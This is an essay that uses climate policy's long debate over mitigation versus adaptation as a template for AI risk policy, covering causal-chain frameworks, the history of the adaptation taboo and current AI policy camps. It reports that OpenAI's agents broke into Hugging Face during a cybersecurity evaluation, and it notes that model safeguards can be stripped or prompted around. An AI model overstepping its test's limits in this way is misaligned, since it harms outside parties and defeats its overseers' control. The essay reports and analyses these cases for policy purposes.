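# Climate policy's debate over mitigation and adaptation as a template for AI risk policy

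## What mitigation and adaptation mean for climate change and for AI

Climate policy has two main responses to global warming. Mitigation reduces the greenhouse gases that cause the warming, and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that still occurs. Governments, scientists and campaigners have argued for decades over whether attention to one weakens the other, how to divide money between them, and how to tell whether adaptation is working. AI policy now faces a similar choice. Governments and companies can restrict what AI systems can do and who can use them. They can also prepare banks, hospitals, elections and power grids for AI systems that spread despite the restrictions. Some AI researchers have borrowed climate vocabulary for this second kind of work, which raises the question of how much of the climate experience applies to AI.

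### The climate terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases" in *Annex I*, the glossary of its sixth assessment's synthesis report. A sink is anything that takes these gases out of the air, such as a growing forest. The glossary defines adaptation, for people, as adjusting to the actual or expected climate and its effects to reduce harm or take advantage of opportunities.

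Emissions cuts and sea walls can both help protect a coastal town from rising seas. An emissions cut reduces the rise itself. Any single cut has a tiny effect, but it reaches every coast, whichever country makes it. A sea wall reduces flooding in one place, up to the height of the wall, without changing the sea level. It works even if every other country goes on burning coal, at least for a while. Sigma Xi's *Confronting Climate Change* (2007) uses nearly the same pair, emissions reductions and dikes, to explain mitigation and adaptation. The emissions cut is an example of prevention, which here means acting on a hazard at its source, whether the hazard is warming or a dangerous AI capability.

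Some storms will still send water over the wall. That flooding is residual damage, the harm that remains after adaptation. The IPCC's nearest term is residual risk, and UN negotiators discuss much of the same harm as "loss and damage". Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt. For the town, it means having the engineers, tax base and planning office to decide on a wall, build it, and raise it when the forecasts change. The IPCC defines resilience more broadly, including the ability to absorb a shock while keeping essential functions going.

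In a well-known summary of the options, John Holdren, a Harvard professor of environmental policy who later became Barack Obama's science adviser, said, "We basically have three choices: mitigation, adaptation and suffering" (Viewpoint Vancouver, *The Daily Alarm*, 29 January 2007). He said society would do some of each, and the open question was the mix. By November, he was predicting more of all three (Harvard Gazette, 2007).

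His slides for a UN meeting that May, *Meeting the Climate-Change Challenge* (2007), explain why neither response is enough on its own. It is already too late for mitigation to prevent substantial climate change, and most adaptation measures cost more and achieve less as the changes get larger. Suffering, in this scheme, is whatever harm the other two do not avoid, which is the same thing as residual damage.

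The formula usefully treats inaction as a choice. The climate journalist David Roberts granted this in a piece that Daily Kos's *Open thread for night owls* excerpted, but he objected that it makes mitigation and adaptation sound interchangeable, as if a unit of either prevented the same amount of suffering. Sea walls illustrate his objection, because a country that spends its money on a wall instead of on cutting emissions changes who is protected as well as how much protection there is.

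### A causal chain for AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to define adaptation for AI. It describes harm from AI as the end of a five-step chain. In development, someone builds a system with a certain capability. In diffusion, the capability becomes available to more users. In use, someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first bad event that results, and the impact is the damage that follows from it.

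Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to automatically write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

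Policy can intervene just before each step. Bernardi and colleagues call the first two kinds of intervention capability-modifying, because they change which capabilities exist or who can access them. The other three are adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. The paper's phishing example starts at the use step, so the first two rows below apply the paper's general examples to phishing.

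| Step | Intervention just before it | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | The developer trains the model to refuse requests for deceptive emails |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and cuts off customers who run scams |
| Use | Adaptive: avoidance | Companies make staff names and contact details harder to find |
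| Initial harm | Adaptive: defence | Companies train staff to spot phishing, install warning tools, and let very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | Adaptive: remedy | The company plants false documents among the real ones; governments make it less attractive for staff with unwritten know-how to work for the foreign buyer |

Each adaptive intervention is meant for a situation in which everything earlier has already gone wrong. Avoidance is for when the criminal has a capable model, defence for when the phishing emails have been sent, and remedy for when the criminal is inside the system. Avoidance can work by making an attack difficult or by giving the criminal more to lose. A prison sentence therefore counts as avoidance, even though it comes last in time, because the threat of it affects the decision to attack. The steps depend on where the analyst starts. Someone worried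 about stolen files in general would list phishing as one of several routes, alongside disloyal employees.

The paper applies the same scheme to election manipulation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Rerunning a manipulated election and providing backup power for hospitals are both examples of remedies. The paper makes no claims about how likely these threats are or how well the measures would work. The framework can be used to find and categorize possible measures, but ranking them requires other methods.

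Bernardi and colleagues draw the comparison with climate change themselves, though only in a footnote. Capability modification resembles climate mitigation, they write, in that both tackle a risk at its source, while adaptation in both fields reduces the impact of what happens nonetheless. (The footnote also cites an OECD estimate that adaptation takes 27 percent of climate finance.)

Clare Heyward's *Time to stop talking about "climate engineering"* (2015) offers a closer climate parallel than the one in the footnote. It sorts climate responses by where they fall between the emission of a gas and the loss of somebody's wellbeing, and lists five: cutting emissions, removing gases from the air, reflecting sunlight, adapting, and providing remedy. Remedy covers compensation and symbolic measures for harm that the first four failed to stop, and Heyward equates it with what climate policy calls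 loss and damage. Bernardi and colleagues include remedy in adaptation. A payment to a phishing victim counts as adaptation in their scheme, while a payment to a flooded country falls under a separate heading in UN talks, with separate politics. Anyone applying a climate finding to AI has to allow for the broader meaning of "adaptation" there.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience to AI as the capacity to run a cycle of three tasks: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the good ones and measure their effect. They cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, that started this cycle early by funding work to harden infrastructure before AI systems that find software flaws had spread widely.

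*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes between a country's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm), its coping capacity in the immediate aftermath of a shock, and its adaptive capacity over the longer term. For a chemical or biological attack, a stockpile of medical countermeasures is coping capacity, and a rule that suppliers must screen orders for synthetic DNA is adaptive capacity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applies these categories to AI companies.

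### The argument for adapting to AI

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on capability-modifying interventions alone. The first is that a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability will therefore cover smaller and smaller actors, perhaps eventually private individuals, and Bernardi and colleagues think enforcing it would be impractical and undesirable.

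They concede that rules aimed only at the most capable models of the day may stay workable for longer. This concession matters because the GPT-3 figures show an old capability becoming cheap, but provide little evidence about whether a government could hold back the newest one for a year or two. The argument from cost therefore supports adaptation to capabilities that have already had time to spread, while for frontier capabilities it mostly implies that restriction delays their spread.

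The second reason is that safeguards fail. Some developers release models without any. Small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Users of a closed model can often get around its restrictions through prompting. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

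Their last reason is that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones, which would be true even if safeguards were perfect. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a would-be bioterrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher. The more a society can adapt, the more of this knowledge it can safely leave available, and the more it can allow the open release of model weights.

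None of this shows that adaptation would be enough, and its proponents ask for it only as a complement. Their main historical evidence is road safety. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of them, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars had not become slower. Seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down. This is a fair example of adaptation to a technology nobody wanted to give up, but the adaptation took decades, and a great many people died in the meantime.

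### Hard cases

Whether a measure counts as mitigation or adaptation depends on where it acts in the causal chain. An airbag is part of the car, but it counts as adaptation because it reduces the harm from a given crash without changing the car's speed. Some measures are harder to classify.

Carbon removal acts after carbon is emitted and before it causes warming. Under the IPCC's wording, it is mitigation because it enlarges a sink. In *Rethinking Climate Engineering Categorization*, Boucher, Forster and colleagues (2014) doubt that the negotiators who wrote sinks into the climate treaties had the full range of later proposals in mind; they were probably thinking of forests and farming. Boucher and colleagues would list removal separately from emissions cuts, and would distinguish removal within a country's own territory from removal that crosses borders or uses the open ocean. Heyward also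 wants a separate category, partly to make the option more visible. These are good reasons to account for removal separately, but it is still mitigation because it reduces the hazard itself: less gas in the air means less warming for everyone.

Reflecting sunlight is harder to classify as mitigation or adaptation. Holdren (2006), in *Mitigation of Human-Caused Climate Change*, counted this kind of "geoengineering" as mitigation, while the IPCC glossary separates the two. White roofs that cool a single city look like adaptation. Boucher and colleagues classify a measure as adaptation if it covers an area about 30 kilometres across and has no detectable effect elsewhere. At around 300 kilometres across, they consider it an intervention in the regional climate.

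Air conditioning is adaptation because it protects people from a given amount of heat, but its electricity use adds to warming. Emissions from cooling could almost double between 2022 and 2050, to 7.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to UNEP's *Amid rising heat, sustainable cooling can slash emissions and save trillions* (2025).

Abajian, Carleton and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the global climate feedback from energy-based adaptation*, estimated how much people's energy responses to warming change the warming itself. They combined estimates of how energy demand responds to daily temperature with the carbon intensity of each country's energy. In a high-emissions scenario, extra electricity use, mostly for cooling, adds 0.06°C of warming by 2099, while lower use of other fuels, mostly because people need less heating, reduces warming by 0.18°C. The net effect is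 0.12°C less warming, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a 0.35°C reduction to a 0.07°C increase.

The two findings are compatible because UNEP counts all growth in cooling, including growth from rising incomes and populations, and leaves out heating. Abajian and colleagues conclude that the feedback breaks the conventional separation between mitigation and adaptation. But it seems enough to keep classifying air conditioning as adaptation while counting its effect on emissions.

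Bernardi and colleagues class chatbot filters that block dangerous questions or answers as capability-modifying rather than as defence, because a filter at the developer's end determines which capabilities reach the user. A spam filter on the victim's inbox is defence, though it may use very similar software. Labels that identify content as AI-generated fall into both of the paper's categories. It lists them among the safeguards a developer can apply when it controls access to a model, and lists tools for tracing where content came from among the defences against election manipulation.

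One entry fits the scheme badly. The paper lists research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish as a defence against loss of control, but elsewhere it treats training a model to behave more safely as capability-modifying. By the paper's own definition, this research is also capability-modifying because it changes the system.

Early access for defenders combines mitigation and adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to supply AI systems for defence, and they note that widely available systems may lag behind the best ones. With early access, a hospital's security team could use the best model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. The repairs are defence, while keeping the model from everyone else in the meantime is a diffusion intervention, without which the defenders would have no head start. Staged release, in which a developer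 widens access gradually, also restricts diffusion, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society time to adapt. Similarly, cutting emissions slows warming, which gives a town longer to build a sea wall. In these cases adaptation can't replace prevention, because it depends on the time that prevention provides.

### The word "mitigation" in AI writing

AI writing often uses "mitigation" more broadly than climate policy does, for any measure that lowers a risk, whether or not it acts at the source. Gandhi and colleagues' phrase "technical and public policy mitigations" covers both mitigation and adaptation in the climate sense. Even when explaining the climate analogy, the blog post on AI resilience describes adapting in order to "mitigate" the harms of climate change. A company that reports its "mitigations" may therefore mean refusals built into a model, advice to its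 customers, or both. It is safer to keep "mitigation" for greenhouse gases and to use "prevention" for action at the source in either field.

### When a climate lesson carries over

Even when climate policy and AI policy use the same terms, a finding about climate applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it are also present for AI. Checking this requires asking why the finding held for climate.

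Holdren argued against relying on mitigation alone because the oceans warm slowly, so past emissions had already committed the world to further warming. His 2006 slides put this at another 0.6°C even if greenhouse gas concentrations stopped rising that day. AI presents a similar problem once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers, because no later rule can recall them. The problem does not apply to capabilities that nobody has developed yet. Holdren also argued against relying on adaptation alone, because costs rise as the changes get larger. That may well be true of AI too, but Bernardi and colleagues offer no measurements of it. They give three reasons why adapting to advanced AI is especially hard: the pace of technological change, the potential scale of the impacts and, in some cases, the indirect path from the use of AI to the harm. They add that this path is often far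 more indirect and unpredictable than for climate change. An engineer can calculate how high a wall must be for a metre of sea-level rise, but a bank preparing for next year's AI models has no comparable figure to use.

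## How climate adaptation came to be shunned and then accepted

In 2007, when Holdren listed adaptation as one of society's three choices, many climate advocates still avoided the subject, and they had an argument for doing so. Anyone who wants governments to restrict AI could make the same argument about preparing society for AI.

### The argument for silence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

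1. The attention and money available for climate change are limited.
2. Talk of adaptation makes cutting emissions look less urgent.
3. Cutting emissions matters more than adapting.
4. Adaptation should therefore stay off the agenda.

People seldom spelled out all of this, and some who accepted one or two of the premises rejected the conclusion.

The best-known attack on adaptation is Al Gore's. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that "we can adapt to just about anything" a "kind of laziness" and an arrogant faith that people would react in time to save themselves. *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming*, by the journalist Madeline Ostrander (2022), says this seemed to cast a pall over the whole field. Taken literally, Gore was attacking overconfidence, which many adaptation researchers dislike too. Lara Hansen, who began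 working on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund in the early 2000s, told Ostrander that unchecked climate change is "unadaptable". But Gore's objection went further. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke (2008), quotes him telling The Economist that year, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", which is the second premise.

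Ian Burton, a geographer who took up climate adaptation in the 1990s, recalled to Ostrander that colleagues who worked on emissions told him, "If you say we need to adapt, then you're undermining our case." He was speaking some thirty years later and slightly in jest, but Britta Horstmann's *Framing Adaptation to Climate Change* (2008) describes similar reasoning among negotiators, citing Burton's writing from 1994 and social scientist Lisa Schipper's 2006 history of adaptation in the UN talks. A country that raised adaptation seemed to lack discipline about cutting emissions. The word "adaptation" also sounded like resignation, while "limitation" of emissions sounded active.

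The French economist Olivier Godard put the second premise in economic terms in 2007, writing that the existence of adaptation strategies leads people, rationally, to damage the environment faster. Michel Damian quoted the line in *Il faut réévaluer la place de l'adaptation dans la politique climatique* (2007) to question it. He thought admitting the need to adapt would make people readier to accept strict emissions policy.

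Some people who want both mitigation and adaptation defend the first premise. Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith (2010), in *Adaptation to Global Warming*, observe that "resources and attention are limited", so readers may easily take a plea for more attention to adaptation as one for less attention to emissions. The Economist reported that environmentalists illustrated the third premise by saying that adapting was a bit like putting out a fire on the Titanic. It was desirable, but the main thing was to change course.

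Even if all three premises are true, they only support giving adaptation a lower priority. Keeping it off the agenda makes sense only if discussing it would reduce emissions cuts enough to cause more harm than adaptation would prevent, and if emissions cuts can still avert most of the harm from climate change. The IPCC had already cast doubt on the second condition in its first major report, in 1990, when it warned that the world "may already be committed" to some change.

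The second premise is a claim about how people behave. In the 1990s and 2000s people mostly argued about it from intuition, but researchers have since tested it in experiments. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called the idea that strong support for adaptation rules out strong support for emissions cuts a straw man. He compared it to saying that support for healthy eating undercuts support for research on heart surgery. A reader of his blog replied that the comparison works better the other way round, because healthy eating is prevention and surgery is later repair, and people may well care less about their diet if they think a surgeon can fix the result. The reader was right about the analogy, but that doesn't show whether people behave this way about the climate.

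### Adaptation before and during the silence

Scientists and officials discussed adaptation fairly freely in the 1980s. The economist Thomas Schelling raised it in a 1980 letter to the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Oreskes and colleagues. A committee under the physicist William Nierenberg took it up in 1983 and concluded that nobody could yet tell whether adaptation or strict emissions cuts would cost more. Later in the decade, a UN advisory group on greenhouse gases and the new IPCC began asking about impacts and adaptation.

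In much of this early discussion, people treated adaptation as a possible substitute for emissions cuts, which probably made it suspect. In 1991 the researcher Jesse Ausubel argued in Nature that societies were already becoming "less vulnerable to climate" as work moved indoors, though he also wrote that year that decarbonising was important. Gore's book came out the following year.

Adaptation never disappeared from official documents. The 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC) obliges developed countries to help particularly vulnerable developing countries with the costs of adaptation. In a 1993 report that Ostrander quotes, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that if climate change is inevitable, "then so is adaptation to climate change".

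Several groups kept quiet about adaptation for reasons that had little to do with protecting emissions cuts. Industry lobbies and right-wing groups that denied the warming could hardly propose adapting to it. Rich countries worried about liability. Schipper, who attended many of the negotiations early in her career, told Ostrander that their response to anything implying responsibility was "Oh, shut that door." Horstmann writes that some large developing countries seemed to fear that if they accepted substantial adaptation money, they would later be expected to make commitments. Oil exporters got negotiators to treat "adaptation" to lost oil sales under the same article as adaptation to climate harm, so progress on one depended on progress on the other.

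Rich governments also had a financial motive to stay silent about adaptation, which would have remained even if every environmentalist had changed their mind about the argument that adaptation was a distraction. Refuting that argument would therefore not have been enough to change the policy, which matters for any comparison with AI.

### How a definition worked against adaptation

*Rethinking the Role of Adaptation in Climate Policy* (Pielke, 1998) was an early academic call for giving adaptation a larger role. Pielke noted that in 1996 the IPCC had called adaptation a "very powerful option" and a complement to cutting emissions, while conceding that researchers had paid little attention to possible trade-offs between the two. In *Misdefining "Climate Change"* (2005), he traced part of the problem to the wording of the climate convention.

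The IPCC counts any change in climate over time as climate change, whatever the cause, while the convention counts only change that comes from human alteration of the atmosphere, beyond natural variability. Pielke gives his students a thought experiment to test the difference. In one world, fossil fuels warm the planet. In the other, Bright Sun World, a slightly stronger sun causes exactly the same warming, floods and droughts. Someone in every class says that Bright Sun World needs no new policy because the cause is natural. Someone else then points out that people on the coast would still want storm-resistant houses and insurance. By the convention's definition, Bright Sun World has no climate change, so these measures would not count as adapting to it.

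The definition also affects how costs and benefits are counted. Suppose a city builds drains that handle both the storms it already has and the worse ones that warming will bring. If adaptation means responding only to warming caused by emissions, the drains count as a cost of emissions, and their benefit in ordinary storms is left out. The side benefits of emissions cuts, meanwhile, are counted. Pielke says that a 1996 IPCC report discussed both costs and benefits for emissions cuts but only costs for adaptation.

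As a result, he writes, the Global Environment Facility, which financed projects under the convention, would pay only for the part of a flood-protection project that matched the extra damage from climate change. A poor country had to calculate that part and find the rest of the money elsewhere. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, reporting on the 2004 climate conference, judged that this made the fund for the least developed countries "in practice, almost inaccessible".

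Pielke's accounting point is convincing. He also shows why the exclusion matters: on the IPCC's assumptions, losses from tropical cyclones in 2050 are 22 to 60 times more sensitive to changes in population and wealth than to changes in the storms themselves. (That is a result about one hazard over half a century. Pielke has agreed elsewhere that the best case for cutting emissions rests on very large long-term effects, such as the loss of ice sheets.)

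It is less clear that the definition caused the neglect. Pielke leaves open why the convention used it. One possible reason he gives is political: a focus on greenhouse gases turns the problem into one of energy policy. If that was the reason, the definition may have only reflected a preference that negotiators already had.

The narrow definition was also useful to poor countries, because their claim on rich countries' money depends on emissions having caused the harm. Harjeet Singh and Indrajit Bose (2018), in *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation*, call this money a climate debt. Pielke agrees with them that climate policy neglected adaptation, but he wants to treat adaptation as part of ordinary development and stop tying its funding to emissions.

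### From Marrakesh to Paris

For several years after the convention took effect in 1994, governments spent most of their effort on the Kyoto Protocol, which dealt with emissions. The field of adaptation stayed so small that Hansen and her colleagues used to joke that all its experts could fit in an elevator. The main decisions in the UN talks, as Singh and Bose trace them, came in this order:

| Year | Meeting | Decision on adaptation |
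|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Signing of the convention | Developed countries must assist vulnerable developing countries with adaptation costs |
| 1995 | COP1, Berlin | Governments plan three stages: studies first, then preparation, then actual projects |
| 2001 | COP7, Marrakesh | Governments set up the Least Developed Countries Fund, the Special Climate Change Fund and the Adaptation Fund |
| 2005 | COP11, Montreal | Governments start a work programme on impacts, vulnerability and adaptation, later named after Nairobi |
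| 2007 | COP13, Bali | Adaptation becomes a separate pillar of the negotiations |
| 2010 | COP16, Cancun | Governments give adaptation the same priority as mitigation and create an Adaptation Committee |
| 2015 | COP21, Paris | Article 7 of the Paris Agreement establishes the Global Goal on Adaptation |

Until Bali, negotiators nearly always discussed adaptation as part of another topic, such as technology transfer or training. The Marrakesh funds were the first real institutions for adaptation, and they paid for the poorest countries to draw up programmes covering their most urgent needs.

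The word "taboo" became prominent in the discussion in February 2007, when Pielke, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz published "Lifting the taboo on adaptation" in Nature. They wrote that advocates of emissions cuts had come to treat adaptation the way the religious right treats sex education, as an ethical compromise that would encourage dangerous experiments. The comparison is apt because the objection to sex education and the second premise both assume that preparing people for a risk leads them to take it. They objected above all to defining adaptation as the cost of failed emissions policy, which they thought left millions of poor people exposed to dangers they already faced. Sarewitz said that people had portrayed adaptation as "a sort of 'selling out'", according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*.

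They also went further than most governments ever did, wanting institutions and investment for adaptation at least equal to those behind the convention and Kyoto. Sarewitz spoke of an "obsession" with reducing human effects on the climate. An advocate of emissions cuts could reasonably interpret this as a demand to change priorities, not just to include adaptation in climate policy.

Gore announced his change of mind in September 2008, saying that poor countries "are vulnerable and need our help". That is a good reason for adapting, but it doesn't answer his old worry that adaptation takes something away from prevention. He could have still believed that and decided the help was worth it anyway. Pielke welcomed the news and warned in a letter to The Economist that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as policymakers treated it as a cost of failing to cut emissions.

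Giving adaptation equal formal status didn't end the dispute. According to Singh and Bose, developed countries tried before the Paris conference to limit national climate pledges to emissions, while a group of developing countries fought to include adaptation and finance. Article 3 of the Paris Agreement covers all three. Article 7 sets a collective adaptation goal that the African Group first drafted. After Paris, developed countries argued that the detailed guidelines for national pledges should cover only emissions. Singh worked for the charity ActionAid and Bose for the Third World Network, and they wrote for an organisation of developing countries, so their account of rich countries' motives gives one side of the dispute. The texts agreed in Cancun and Paris support their main claim about formal status.

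Katy Harris (2025), in *Humanity's Next Task*, counts 144 countries that have begun national adaptation plans since the Paris Agreement, but finds that too little is being done to carry them out. Some critics also remain suspicious of adaptation. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls it a tool for postponing "politically uncomfortable realities", and campaigners make the same charge against the fossil fuel industry.

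### Why attitudes changed

The usual explanation for why adaptation became accepted is that some warming had become unavoidable. This is the best reason for adapting, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The IPCC raised the possibility of unavoidable warming in 1990, and the silence about adaptation continued through the decade.

The IPCC's later reports fit the dates better. Its third assessment came out in 2001, the year of Marrakesh, and its fourth in 2007, the year of Bali. Horstmann judges that the first two assessments gave adaptation virtually no attention. Singh and Bose credit the later reports with helping to bring about both turns, and Roberts and Huq note in *Coming Full Circle* that the UN agenda widened as the IPCC's predictions became more severe. But the reports' novelty can be exaggerated. Damian writes that the world had to wait until 2007 for scientists to affirm that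 warming would persist for centuries, yet Pielke quotes the IPCC saying almost the same thing in 2001. The reports probably did more to make the evidence hard to dismiss than to change its basic content.

Meanwhile, emissions policy was visibly failing. President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would not implement the Kyoto Protocol, and Ostrander says this is partly why the Marrakesh agreements contained far more on adaptation. Schipper (2007), in *Climate Change Adaptation and Development*, lists frustration with slow progress on emissions among the causes of the shift toward adaptation. Such failure undermines the argument for silence about adaptation, because there is little point in protecting a policy from distraction if it isn't working.

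Damian notes that in May 2007 Bush put adaptation first among his proposals for a new climate agreement. Advocates had some reason, then, to fear that adaptation would appeal to people with little interest in cutting emissions.

Developing countries had been pressing for help since before the convention existed, and the small island states had raised the matter from 1991. Because the pressure was constant, it can't by itself explain a change in 2001 or 2007. Their bargaining position may have changed. Rich countries increasingly wanted developing countries to limit their own emissions, and in 2008 Horstmann wrote that progress on emissions in the talks depended on progress on adaptation and vice versa. Western governments and media thought the 2006 Nairobi conference had achieved nothing tangible, while developing countries considered it an advance because it had dealt with adaptation and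 how to pay for it.

Disasters are the weakest of the usual explanations for why adaptation came to be accepted. Singh and Bose tie the turning points to scientific reports rather than particular storms. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, between the Marrakesh and Bali conferences, but the adaptation funds had been created four years earlier. Disasters may have mattered more to the public and to city governments than to negotiators.

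Most plausibly, the failure of emissions policy weakened resistance to adaptation, the IPCC reports gave negotiators an authority to cite, and developing countries used this opportunity to get adaptation into the treaties. The evidence is mostly the order of events and participants' recollections, so how much each cause mattered remains a guess.

### Taboo or neglect

The people who popularised the word "taboo" wanted more adaptation, and the term suited their case. One can reasonably object that much of what they described was ordinary neglect.

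If adaptation was taboo, people who raised it should have met disapproval. Burton's recollections and Gore's remarks are evidence that they did, at least from environmentalists and researchers working on emissions. But the IPCC, the US Congress's technology office and the convention itself all discussed adaptation publicly during the supposed taboo. Damian, who does use the word "taboo", also gives more practical reasons for the neglect. Adaptation was hard to define and to separate from development, nobody could estimate its cost precisely, and it had no obvious policy tool. Emissions policy had a clear target and two ready-made tools, taxes and tradable permits. Damian found no use of the term "adaptation" in a 2002 report on the greenhouse effect by the French government's economic advisers, or in the well-known ecological pact that the campaigner Nicolas Hulot published in 2006. Those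 omissions could reflect disapproval, but they could just as well mean that the writers had never given adaptation much thought.

The word "adaptation" also had a bad name for an unrelated reason. *Adapting to Climate Change*, an article in the IDS Bulletin, says that social scientists studying natural hazards used the term in the 1970s, and that political ecologists then attacked their theory for ignoring power and inequality as causes of vulnerability. By this account, the term became unmentionable "in polite society", as Burton put it in 1994, until the IPCC and the UN talks revived it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Nature commentary, however, dates the start of the taboo to roughly those years.

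"Taboo" fairly describes how environmental advocates and emissions researchers treated adaptation from about 1990 to 2007. Rich governments avoided discussing it mainly because of who would have to pay. Many other policymakers and researchers simply neglected it. The distinction matters in practice because a taboo can end when prominent people change their minds, as Gore did, whereas ending neglect takes money, staff and workable measures.

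### Whether AI policy has such a taboo

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, asks whether AI safety has "a similar flinch", with technical alignment and governance overshadowing other responses. The essay gives no data. One way to look into the question is to examine what the main camps in AI policy think about adaptation.

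Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This restriction-first position relies on an extreme form of the climate argument's third premise, that prevention matters more. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, in which case no society could adapt to it. They do not need the second premise, because someone can hold their view and still want hospitals to have better defences against today's AI.

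**Resilience first.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the opposite priority in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology even after it works. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, because they think it is very hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few companies whose failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means taking steps before any harm occurs to help society limit the damage. On phishing, for instance, they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the main defences have to be in email systems and browsers.

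Gore feared that adapting to climate change would detract from preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the reverse worry about AI, that prevention will make society worse at adapting. Their worry has no close equivalent in climate policy, because cutting emissions doesn't generally make it harder to build a sea wall.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their forecast to justify prioritizing resilience. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed that forecast in a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI was already spreading much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor said. The two groups later wrote a joint piece on their common ground, including their agreement that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. *Notes from the other existential risk* welcomes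 that piece as a better use of time than arguing about dates.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is also difficult for the resilience-first view. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm to an outside company came from a developer's own testing and did not depend on adoption of the system. Slow adoption gives society no extra time to prepare for that kind of harm. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, but so would tighter restrictions on the test.

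Bernardi and colleagues call for adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes them in support of the same view. Climate policy ended up with roughly this combination. Of the three positions, it is the easiest to accept and the least informative, since it leaves open how much of each to do.

None of these camps treats talk of adaptation as a betrayal, at least in the works above. That is evidence against a taboo, though one could still operate informally in hiring and grant decisions, as Burton's recollections suggest it did for climate adaptation.

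Research agendas offer some evidence on whether AI policy neglects adaptation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by a large international group of AI researchers, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. Societal resilience is one topic within the third area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, includes a section on building societal resilience. Both documents include adaptation but give it a small place beside technical work, which is closer to its treatment in the early IPCC assessments than to a ban on the subject. The small share is hard to interpret, because technical researchers wrote much of the Singapore agenda and would list the problems they know how to work on.

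*Notes from the other existential risk* reports that when Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64 percent named job loss, the most common answer, and 27 percent named rogue AI, the least common. Much of the policy response to job loss would be adaptation, such as retraining and income support. If safety researchers concentrate on the least common worry, the public may be getting less work on adaptation than it would choose. But the survey doesn't measure where researchers' effort goes. Measuring that would require counting grants, staff and papers at each step of Bernardi and colleagues' causal chain.

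Money for resilience has begun to come from a leading AI developer, which has no parallel in climate policy. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". In the climate talks, the countries most responsible for emissions resisted discussing adaptation because they expected to have to pay for it. OpenAI's support makes a similar silence less likely in AI policy, and it gives advocates of restriction a reason other than taboo to be suspicious of adaptation.

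## Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for prevention

Researchers have tested in more than a dozen experiments whether hearing about adaptation, or about another remedy for warming, makes people care less about cutting emissions. In most, talk of adaptation or solar geoengineering changed support for emissions cuts very little, and where support did change, it rose more often than it fell. These experiments measured the views of ordinary citizens in the minutes after they read a text or watched a video, but Gore and the climate negotiators worried about what governments would do over decades, which is much harder to test.

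### Two predictions and a borrowed term

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) set out two rival hypotheses in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* The risk compensation hypothesis is that a remedy makes a danger feel smaller, so people do less to prevent it. The risk salience hypothesis is that hearing about a remedy makes the danger feel real, so people want more prevention. Someone who reads about a planned sea wall might conclude that the town will be safe, or might realise for the first time that their street could flood. Both reactions can occur in the same audience, so an average effect of zero doesn't show that nobody reacted.

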